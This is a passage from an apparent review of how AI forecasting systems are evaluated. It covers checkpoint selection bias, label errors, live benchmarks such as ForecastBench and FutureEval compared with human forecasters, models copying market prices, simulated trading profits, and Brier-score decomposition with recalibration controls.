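| Equally good candidates | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
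| 5 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The exaggeration disappears if the developer chooses the checkpoint on one set of questions, the validation set, and reports its score on another. Ye and colleagues did this for AlphaBet, using 80 separate events from January and February 2026 to choose checkpoints and settings. Chandak and colleagues also kept separate validation questions for OpenForecaster. With a small validation set, the developer may choose a poor checkpoint, but the final score is not inflated.

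Ye and colleagues used the test to identify the strongest of AlphaBet's three versions, but they report all three. The best version scored 0.626 and the runner-up 0.630, so this choice hardly affects the headline gain.

Turtel and colleagues don't describe a validation set. They compared four training algorithms on the test questions, then reported a larger run of the best one, ReMax, on the same questions. If the four were equally good, choosing the one with the best score would exaggerate the result by at most about 0.006 on average. That is about a quarter of the total gain of 0.025 and more than half of the lead over o1.

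Mantic tracked its model's progress on the test questions and reports that further training brought no improvement. The post does not make clear how Mantic chose the final checkpoint. If it chose the one that did best on the test questions, the final score is somewhat too high.

A bigger concern is that Mantic appears to have chosen the post's "optimal" combination of models by searching for the best score on the test questions. The combination uses two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. With ten candidate models, there are 2,002 ways to fill the five places. Many of them would score nearly the same, so which one scores best on at most 202 questions is partly luck. The finding that the trained model is among the hardest to replace comes from the same search. Mantic could have checked it by choosing the combination on half of the questions and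 scoring it on the other half.

Researchers can also choose the test period. Mantic preferred the tournament from the second quarter of 2025 to the more recent one from the autumn, because the autumn questions separated strong and weak forecasters less well. Weak separation may be a fair sign of poor questions. But a tournament can also separate forecasters well by chance, and choosing one because it did so tends to make differences between models look larger. The choice would be more worrying if Mantic had made it after seeing its own trained model's results on both tournaments, but nothing in the post suggests that it did.

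Comparing many pairs of systems creates the same problem as comparing many checkpoints. If ten independent comparisons each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five ways of organising a group of forecasting models on about 100 markets and compared all ten pairs. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in three pairs. All three included the same set-up, so these results were not independent. No pair remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

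Schneider and Schramm tested deliberation in four conditions without correcting for multiple tests. Their one significant Brier result has a p-value of 0.014, just above the 0.0125 threshold that the simplest correction for four tests would set. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, guards against selective reporting by running every pairwise comparison and correcting for all of them.

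### Wrong labels and uneven questions

Wrongly resolved questions shrink the measured difference between well-calibrated forecasters. Suppose that half of the events in a test have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows each event's chance gets an expected Brier score of 0.09, and one who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. If 5% of the questions, chosen at random, are resolved wrongly, the better forecaster's score worsens to 0.122 while the other's stays at 0.25, so the gap shrinks from 0.16 to 0.128. Random errors at this rate reduce the expected gap between any two well-calibrated forecasters by a fifth. A real gain of 0.01 then looks like 0.008, and detecting it takes about 4,900 questions instead of 3,100.

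Wrong labels also favor cautious forecasts, especially under the log score, which is far more sensitive to a single mistake than the Brier score. Suppose that one of 202 questions is wrongly resolved Yes, after one model gave it a 0.1% probability and another gave it 10%. That label alone changes the gap between their average log scores by 3.3 points on Metaculus's scale, almost half of Mantic's gain from training. It changes the gap between their average Brier scores by less than 0.001.

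Label errors can also be systematic. If a language model resolves the questions and has the same misconceptions as the forecaster, some wrong forecasts will be scored as correct. Checking a random sample of labels by hand would estimate the error rate, but the questions on which two models disagree most deserve the closest check because they contribute most to the measured difference between the models.

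Even with perfect labels, an average Brier score gives most weight to uncertain questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster correctly predicts whether each rare event will happen but says 0.5 on every toss-up, and gets an average score of 0.125. Another gives every rare event its 5% base rate but lowers the Brier score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score, although the first would be far more useful to someone worried about disasters. Perfect foresight of the rare events can improve the average by only 0.024. Developers can reveal such differences by reporting the two groups separately, provided they define the groups before seeing the results.

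### Separating luck from a real gain

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods. These need different as-of dates as well as different resolution dates. If a model forecasts both the first and second quarters of 2025 from September 2024, the presidential election affects both tests, and a lucky bet on the winner raises both scores. If the second test has an as-of date in January 2025 instead, every model may already have the election result. A forecaster that bets everything on one even-odds event per period has a 1 in 2 chance of winning one test, but only a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four if there are four tests and their key events are unrelated.

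Separate test periods are hard to find for a recent model because a clean backtest has to start after the model's training cutoff. A developer can extend the record with live tests, but tournaments also need enough independent questions for a difference to be statistically significant.

A written plan, registered before the test begins, prevents much of the selection described above. It should fix the checkpoint, the main score, the test period, the rules for excluding questions and the way of grouping them into events. It should also state the smallest gain that the test can detect. If that is 0.016, a developer hoping for a gain of 0.01 will know before running the test that it is unlikely to detect such a gain and that an apparent success may be luck.

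Asking a model the same question several times makes its score more precise by averaging out the randomness of its answers, but not the randomness of the outcome, which happened only once.

Testing on more questions does not remove the luck of a single training run either. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce models of different quality because training involves random choices. Ye and colleagues note that their intervals cover variation across questions for the checkpoints they report, so the intervals do not show how well the method would do if someone repeated the training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating two of their five scoring-rule conditions from three starting points.

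The error from testing only one training run depends on how much scores vary between runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.005. If the standard deviation of the paired score differences is 0.2, a test of 3,136 independent questions has a standard error of 0.0036, but the total error in estimating what the training method achieves is 0.0061. Averaging the scores of four runs reduces the total error to 0.0044. With only one run, the total error would not fall below 0.005 however many questions the test had.

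## Live tests and comparison with human forecasts

A live test asks questions whose outcomes are not yet known, so neither a model's training text nor a search result can contain the answers. The research group Epoch AI therefore describes the live benchmark ForecastBench as having no risk of training contamination.

A live test can still include questions whose outcomes are already known if they stay open after the event. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions* notes that most Polymarket prices are very close to 0 or 1, often because the result is known but nobody has closed the market yet. The company, also behind the training work of Turtel and colleagues, used only questions priced between 0.05 and 0.95 in its live test.

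### How the main live tests work

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, assembles each round of questions ten days before the forecasts are due. For questions from prediction platforms, the prompt includes the market price on the day of assembly. A program checks every night for questions that have resolved. A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its submission. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

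Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that the selection wouldn't inflate their score on the 99 shared questions. It then compared the bots' median forecast with the Pros' median, using averages instead for numerical questions.

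The Metaculus Cup is simpler. People and bots enter the same contest as individuals and collect points.

All three tests are slow, and short-range questions dominate their results because they resolve first. Good Judgment objected in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly template questions and those with the nearest dates. A season of FutureEval yields about a hundred questions that both bots and Pros have answered, far too few to detect a 0.01 difference in Brier score between unrelated models.

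### Where AI forecasters stand

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, a one-sided test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference in accuracy between these systems and superforecasters, but that does not show that they are equally accurate. The Institute acknowledges this and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

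Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. Dominus calculates that its Brier score on these questions was 0.022 better than the market's, while the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±0.017, so the 0.005 gap between them is less than half its standard error.

The models and the superforecasters also did not answer the same questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that models which keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. The Institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing forecasts from the two periods becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

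The resulting error could favor either the models or the human forecasters. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now, and the comparison understates the models' relative skill. But today's superforecasters can use language models too and might do better than they did in 2024, in which case the comparison overstates it.

FutureEval avoids this problem because bots and Pros answer the same questions in the same season. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pro team, based on the two teams' log scores. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well.

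| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

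In summer 2026, the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, but a real lead of several points for either side is consistent with the data. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The large change came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The summer figures are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, except for the interval, which is calculated from the lead and the p-value.

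Only the best bots come close to matching the human forecasters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Among individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

Bots have done well in the Metaculus Cups. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but warns that these placings are "more like exhibition results" than the results of strict head-to-head contests.

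A rank in an open contest also depends heavily on how committed the other entrants are. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the site's own bots, a general model with a news search, came 33rd in the spring Cup. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but only 33rd of the 54 who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that specialised systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models are about six months behind. The FutureEval results are consistent with specialised systems equalling top humans, but the evidence that they do better is weaker and comes mainly from the Cups and Cassi's narrow lead on market questions.

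### Why this progress says little about training

Most of the leading entrants whose methods are public use general-purpose models in a scaffold. Mantic beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Cup, and says in its post for Thinking Machines that it achieved its 2025 results "without fine-tuning". The post describes off-the-shelf models with specialised research as the most successful tournament approach to date. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring FutureEval bot tournament, runs several news and web searches in parallel, passes the results to general-purpose models and combines several runs. Cassi's system also uses an ensemble of models to make forecasts from retrieved news.

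Both general models and the scaffolds built around them have improved quickly. Metaculus estimated in May 2026 that general models gain about 0.9 points per question each month in its tests. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots scored 5 to 11 points more than the same models with a plain prompt. The bot team's score rose by about 19 points relative to the Pros over roughly nine months. Better models could account for about 8 of these points, and better scaffolds might well account for the rest. This estimate is crude, but it can explain the whole gain without forecasting-specific training.

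It is less clear which part of a scaffold matters. Metaculus cites a live test of another system, the AIA Forecaster, whose Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* found no differences beyond noise among eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups. The choice of search provider may therefore hardly matter, although having search clearly helps.

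Some strong entrants use trained models. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026, combines models it has trained with commercial ones in a proprietary multi-agent system, so its ranking does not show how much the training contributed. Developers of general models may also have trained them on forecasting questions without announcing it. Mantic says only that these developers have not done so "to our knowledge".

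### The live comparison that would isolate training

To isolate the effect of training, a developer would freeze the trained model and its untrained base before the questions open, put both in the same scaffold, and record their forecasts on the same questions at the same hour. If both versions receive identical articles, the comparison measures how well they turn evidence into probabilities. If each runs its own searches with the same tools, the comparison also measures skill at research. The developer should hide the crowd forecast from both. A third version, trained without outcome rewards, could serve as a control.

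On 25 July 2025, Lightning Rod Labs asked several models about every Polymarket question that was due to resolve within a month, had at least $1,000 in trades and passed the company's price filter. The models included Foresight-32B, which the company had trained on fewer than 10,000 examples, and Qwen3-32B, the base model before that training. None of the models saw the market price. A month later, 251 questions had resolved.

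| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.253 | 0.192 |
| Foresight-32B, trained | 0.199 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.170 | – |

The gain of 0.054 is too large to be ordinary question-to-question luck, and leaked outcomes cannot explain it, so it is the best live evidence that training can improve a model's forecasts. But it comes from a single test by Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the model, and every forecast was made on the same day. The company says that all models got identical prompts and news in its backtests, but does not explicitly say this about the live test. The base model was also easy to beat, since a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better. Finally, a live test does not separate forecasting skill from the newer facts that a model learns in training.

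Later live results for the company's models don't include a comparison with the same model before forecasting training. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V1 32B* reports that the same model was in ForecastBench's top five in January 2026, the only one not from a frontier developer. Lightning Rod Labs' *How We Built the Number 1 AI Forecaster* puts its successor, Foresight V3, first on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark from the University of Chicago, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Prophet Arena gives every model the same context, so better search cannot explain the ranking, but the models differ in many ways besides forecasting training. Still, it seems unlikely that a 32-billion-weight model without forecasting training would have ranked alongside frontier developers' models.

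Mantic has published only a backtest of its trained model, and Metaculus said in May 2026 that the live performance of some fine-tuned models was unknown. Metaculus already runs dozens of bots with one shared prompt, so it could add a trained model and the base model it was trained from to the next season without designing anything new.

### Matching the crowd by copying it

A model can equal the crowd without any ability to forecast if it can see the crowd's forecast. Let m be the market price, and suppose that the model reports m + d, where d is its deviation from the price. If y is the outcome, its improvement over the market's squared error is

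(m − y)² − (m + d − y)² = 2d(y − m) − d²

If the deviations are unrelated to the market's mistakes, the first term averages zero and the model scores worse than the market by the average of d². A model that copies the market price and adds random errors of five percentage points therefore scores only 0.0025 worse than the market, and would look like an excellent forecaster on a leaderboard.

ForecastBench shows participants the market price in its main tournament format, and Dominus calculated the score they would get by copying it. The table gives the published scores for market questions, converted back to Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty.

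| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price in the prompt | 0.102 |
| Copying the price exactly | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 0.055 |

The baseline models' error fell by more than half when they were shown the price, but it would have been lower still if they had submitted the price as their forecast. On the leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a forecaster that only copied the price.

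Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than "the price they were handed", but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would do worse than this newer price by about 0.008 on average, which could count as significantly worse over thousands of questions. No entry significantly beat the newer price after correction for 527 tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters each did so in a single uncorrected test.

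Good Judgment pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. This doesn't prove that the model copied the prices, because a good forecaster who agreed with the market would also produce a high correlation. Human forecasters use market prices too, and one superforecaster explained a forecast with the words "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

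A study of training runs the risk that outcome rewards teach a model to rely on a market price in its prompt. This is sensible and would raise the model's score on any test that supplies a price, but it would not improve its forecasts on questions that have no market.

### What a model adds to the crowd

Hiding the price prevents copying, but it still does not show whether a model knows anything the crowd does not. To find out, a tester can mix the two forecasts, moving only a fraction w of the way from the price to the model's forecast. Let A be the average of d(y − m), which is positive if the model tends to deviate in the right direction, and D the average of d². The mixture improves on the market by

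2wA − w²D

which is largest when w = A/D, where it equals A²/D. On its own, with w = 1, the model beats the market only if A is more than half of D. The best mixture beats the market whenever A is above zero. A model that loses to the crowd can therefore still improve it.

Turtel and colleagues' best model had a Brier score of 0.190, against 0.151 for Polymarket, so 2A − D was −0.039. If the model typically differed from the price by about 24 points, D would be 0.06, A would be 0.0105, and the best weight on the model would be 0.175. The mixture would then score about 0.149, an improvement of only about 0.002 over the market. The tester has to choose the weight using earlier questions, because a weight fitted to the test questions would always appear to help.

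*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, applies this kind of measure to 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that frontier models add almost nothing to a liquid market price, and that the amount does not rise with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one human round available. The preprint also finds a weight like w too noisy for ranking models, and it notes that subtracting the market's Brier score leaves the ranking of models on the same questions unchanged. The result concerns frontier models and predates the July leaderboard, so it does not contradict Cassi's good score. It does suggest that a model can reach parity on a leaderboard without knowing more than the crowd.

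Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet's log scores with the crowd's, and every model they tested did worse than the crowd. The untrained model was 0.726 behind, about the same as giving every option an equal chance (0.727). Training reduced the gap to 0.399, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, at 0.364. Because the scores use natural logarithms, these gaps mean that on a typical question the untrained model gave the actual outcome about 48% of the probability that the crowd gave it, and AlphaBet about 67%. This was a backtest on archived news, and traders had many other sources. The crowd was more accurate, but the gaps don't establish whether mixing in AlphaBet's forecasts would have improved the crowd's.

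### Losing to the market and still making money

Turtel and colleagues' best model earned $52 in a trading simulation by betting one share at a time, even though its Brier score was worse than Polymarket's. A share in Yes costs the market price and pays $1 if the event happens. In a later live test, Lightning Rod Labs had a model buy one share whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than the model's calibration error.

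Suppose that a share costs 50 cents, the true chance is 55%, and the model's forecast is 80%. The market's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the model's is 0.31, which is worse because 80% is much further from the true chance than 50% is. But the model buys Yes and earns an average of 5 cents per share. The profit per share depends only on choosing the right side of the price, whereas the Brier score also penalises the size of the deviation, through the d² term. The betting rule also lets a model skip questions where its forecast is close to the market price, while the Brier score counts every question.

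In the live test, too, the market had a better Brier score than any of the models, yet Foresight-32B and OpenAI's o3 both made simulated profits.

If the market's prices had been right and the events independent, the total profit on 1,265 one-share bets would have had a standard deviation of at most about $18. The $52 profit is therefore probably not pure chance, though that conclusion would be weaker if some questions depended on the same events. The profit is only about 4 cents per question. Real traders pay fees, buy at a slightly higher price than they can sell at, and drive the price up when they buy more than a few shares. Their money is also tied up until the market resolves. A few cents of such costs on every trade would remove most of the profit.

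Comparing a model with the market does not cancel out the effect of leakage, as Lightning Rod Labs acknowledges. The company still advertises a profit of over 10% in "live trading simulations" on its model page, but the results in the linked paper came from a backtest.

Real trading includes all the costs and leaves no room for leakage. The reported gains are very large, but they are self-reported. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a start-up, which Alexander later identifies as Preseen, says that its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims but presents no account statements, and both companies sell forecasts. The reports may also be skewed towards successes, because founders whose bots lost money have little reason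 to mention it publicly.

Even an audited profit would be hard to interpret, because a trader can make money by reacting to news faster than others or by exploiting badly worded rules. Growth from $35 to $2 million also depends on the size of each bet as well as on the forecasts. It is also unclear from these accounts whether anyone had trained the models to forecast.

### Whether live tests should replace backtests

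Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on backtests. One system it discusses scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The system led only after a statistical adjustment that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

Improvements made on past data can also disappear in live use. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding agreement with its community's forecasts, and the new prompt beat the old one by that measure. In the live autumn 2025 tournament, the new prompt scored 2.76 points per question on about 350 questions, against 4.71 for the old one. Only the live test revealed this failure, which may have come from optimising for the community's forecasts instead of actual outcomes, rather than from backtesting.

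Live tests are slow and exclude later models. Lightning Rod Labs, for instance, could not include GPT-5 because OpenAI released it after the forecasts were due. *Hindcast* (2026) argues that resolved market questions provide both a known outcome and a human forecast from the as-of date, and that waiting for open questions gives up both. A live test can also record market prices, however, so only its outcomes come late. *Hindcast*'s protocol fixes the evidence available on the as-of date so that researchers can rerun the test as new models appear.

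Some systems that did well in backtests have also done well in live tests. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench rounds and 0.100 on 64 live markets. But the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and the system's developers say that 64 markets are too few to tell whether its accuracy differs from that of the market consensus. Metaculus says that bot makers who never backtest have stayed competitive, so doing well in both kinds of test does not show that backtesting helped.

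To test whether AI now forecasts better than people, researchers should probably use a live test instead of a backtest, because any leaked information about outcomes helps only the AI. The two work better together for testing whether training improved a model. Researchers can use a backtest to choose among dozens of checkpoints and rewards, then run the chosen model and its untrained base in a live test to see whether the gain survives. If the gain shrinks, backtesting both models on the same questions after they resolve would help show whether leakage or a change in the questions was responsible.

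## Which part of the forecast improved

A gain that holds up in a live test is real, but it can have several sources. Training may have taught the model how often questions end in Yes, made it less overconfident, improved its searches, or made it better at telling events that will happen from those that won't. The first two are the least impressive, because a simple correction to the untrained model's probabilities can often produce the same gain.

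### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute them, a tester groups the forecasts by stated probability, as for the expected calibration error. Using the same symbols as before, with ȳ for the share of all questions that ended in Yes,

miscalibration = Σ (n_b / N) · (p̄_b − ȳ_b)²

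discrimination = Σ (n_b / N) · (ȳ_b − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every model tested on them. Suppose 20% of the questions resolve Yes. The third forecaster below divides all the questions into two equal groups, one where 35% resolve Yes and one where 5% do, and gives every question its group's rate as the probability.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
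|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.35 for half, 0.05 for half | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |

If training moved a model from the first row to the third, its developer would report a gain of 0.0625. Learning the base rate would account for 0.04 of that, and discrimination for only 0.0225.

The second forecaster gives every event the same probability, so although it is perfectly calibrated, it is useless to anyone who has to decide which events to prepare for. Evidence that training halved a model's calibration error therefore doesn't show that the model got better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

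The split is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical and approximate otherwise. It is also noisy in small tests. With 300 questions in ten groups and a 20% base rate, chance adds about 0.005 to both miscalibration and discrimination. The two errors cancel in the Brier score, but 0.005 is nearly a quarter of the discrimination in the example.

### A rough split of two published gains

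Developers often publish a calibration error without the full split. Squaring that error gives the smallest miscalibration compatible with it, which is enough for a rough estimate. The table does this for the comparison of scoring rules by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues and for Lightning Rod Labs' live test, both covered in earlier sections.

| Trained model | Total gain | From calibration | From discrimination |
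|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained with the Brier reward | 0.021 | about 0.009 | about 0.012 |
| Foresight-32B | 0.054 | about 0.033 | about 0.021 |

The true miscalibration could be larger before or after training, so the split could shift either way. For GPT-OSS-120B, the AUC also rose from 0.725 to 0.751, which confirms that discrimination improved. For Foresight-32B, calibration may account for about three fifths of the gain, which is plausible because the base model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

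Free-form scores split in a similar way. If a model states probability q for a group of answers of which a share a is right, its average score is 2qa − q², which equals a² − (q − a)². Averaging over all groups gives

free-form score = accuracy² + discrimination − miscalibration

where discrimination now means giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-form questions, accuracy on their validation set rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score from −0.009 to 0.086. The squared accuracy rose by only 0.013. The other 0.082 of the gain came from attaching better probabilities to the answers.

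Another of their experiments shows that calibration and the overall score can move in opposite directions. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate reasoning texts by Grok-3-Mini and then applied their usual reinforcement learning. This model had higher accuracy and almost perfect calibration but a slightly worse Brier score, apparently compared with OpenForecaster 8B. By the formula above, its probabilities must have separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well.

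### Recalibrating the untrained model

The decomposition suggests a control. A developer has the untrained model forecast the training questions, fits a simple correction to its probabilities, and applies it to the same model's test forecasts. The trained model then has to beat these corrected forecasts.

The usual correction is Platt scaling:

logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 0.5, and b shifts all of them towards Yes or No. If a is positive, the correction preserves the ranking of the events, so it cannot change the AUC.

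Suppose the untrained model in the 20% example already separates the two halves, but forecasts 0.6 and 0.2 when the correct probabilities are 0.35 and 0.05. Platt scaling with a = 1.30 and b = −1.15 changes its forecasts to 0.35 and 0.05, which lowers its score from 0.18 to 0.1375. A trained model that also scored 0.1375 would have gained nothing over fitting those two numbers to the untrained model's forecasts.

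In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran this control on biology. A model reads up to 16 related experimental results and estimates the probability that a hypothesis is true, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain cancer cell line. Half of the hypotheses are true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5. The best Qwen3-30B-A3B model that the team trained with a proper score reached 0.177.

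Platt scaling brought the untrained models' calibration close to that of the trained ones. It could not improve how well they ranked outcomes by likelihood, so the best trained model kept its lead in AUC, at 0.820 against 0.752 for Claude Opus 5. In this test, then, training improved discrimination, which recalibration could not do. Igoe and colleagues object that recalibration is no substitute for training because it needs known outcomes. That matters when a model is used in practice, but it doesn't weaken the control, since their training also used known outcomes, 32,000 for each of three areas of biology.

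A developer can make the control stricter by letting b differ between question sources. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this for ForecastBench, where its model was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from the statistical database DBnomics. A trained model that beats this version has learned more than the average error for each source. According to the paper, when a question appears with several as-of dates, fitting on one date and testing on another can make the correction look better than it is, so a fair test requires leaving whole questions out of the fit.

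The correction also has to be fitted. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that Platt scaling gave its averaged forecasts a better Brier score than the other corrections it tried, mostly by moving hedged forecasts towards 0 or 1. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* applied a fixed value of a = √3, which turns 0.3 into 0.19, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A developer who used an unfitted correction like this as the control would make training look better than it was.

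In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built a more powerful corrector for news events, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. This language model with 1 billion weights takes the question and another model's forecast as input and outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, whose mean is the corrected forecast. Training on outcomes alone can fit only the mean. For example, the distributions Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they get the same score whatever happens, even though the second is much wider. The team therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket.

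They trained it on 7,824 questions that had resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They report that it generally beat both simple corrections and models trained specifically for forecasting, and further improved those models. Xu and colleagues cite this result when they warn that training may get credit for repairing a distortion that a simpler calibrator could fix. They call for a comparison in which both methods get the same data, model and computing budget.

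The result strongly challenges claims that training is necessary, but it is weaker evidence about what models learn from training. The calibrator's input includes the question, so it can learn which topics usually end in Yes, as a question-only classifier does, and improve discrimination as well as calibration. It also learns from human forecasts, unlike a model trained only on outcomes, and its training questions came from the same two platforms as the test questions.

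*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses recalibration to measure how much a language model adds to probabilities from an outside source. On 4,974 questions, the outside probabilities scored 0.0757 after Platt scaling fitted to earlier questions. A system that combined them with a language model scored 0.0732. Comparing the system with the uncorrected probabilities would have mixed the model's contribution with the benefit of recalibration.

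Another control is to give the base model a scaffold instead of training it. Ye and colleagues did this with AlphaBet's base model, GLM-4.5-Air, using a scaffold called BLF, which makes the model keep a written record of its beliefs and averages four forecasts. On Forecast-Dojo, BLF improved the model's multi-outcome Brier score from 0.731 to 0.671, more than half of AlphaBet's improvement to 0.626. On FutureX, BLF improved the score only from 0.612 to 0.592, while AlphaBet reached 0.528. Some of BLF's benefit probably comes from averaging, which Ye and colleagues did not apply to AlphaBet's forecasts.

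### Better evidence or better use of it

Recalibration changes only the last step of a forecast, but a model that does its own research can also improve by finding better evidence. Ye and colleagues prove that, without leakage, a forecast's expected shortfall from the best possible one is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap.

For example, a model might find articles that fit two equally common situations, one where the full archive would support a probability of 0.8 and one where it would support 0.4. The best forecast from those articles alone is 0.6, and missing the rest of the archive adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected Brier score. If the model forecasts 0.9, misjudging the articles it found adds another 0.3², or 0.09.

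To measure the two gaps, Ye and colleagues saved the search results and articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each found for the test's 797 combinations of question and date. They kept four sets from each model per combination and removed the models' queries, reasoning and predictions. Four models then forecast from the saved sets, all with the same prompt and no tools. Each score with articles is an average over 12,752 forecasts, and each score without them is an average over 3,188. The table gives multi-outcome Brier scores, where lower is better.

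| Model reading the articles | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles | Gain from AlphaBet's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 | 0.012 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 | 0.016 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 | 0.014 |
| AlphaBet's lead over untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.035 | |

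Every reader did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, AlphaBet beat its base model by 0.058 to 0.060. All of these differences are statistically significant. When each model used its own articles, AlphaBet beat the base model by 0.074, and about four fifths of that gain comes from making better forecasts from the same articles.

The headline gain on the same test was larger, at 0.105. AlphaBet scored almost the same in both experiments, but the untrained model improved from 0.731 to 0.702 when it only had to read saved articles. One likely reason is that unusable answers got the worst possible score in the main experiment but were scored as equal probabilities in the saved-article experiment. The untrained model may also perform poorly in long research sessions. Either way, nearly 0.03 of the headline gain seems to come from operating more reliably rather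 than judging evidence better.

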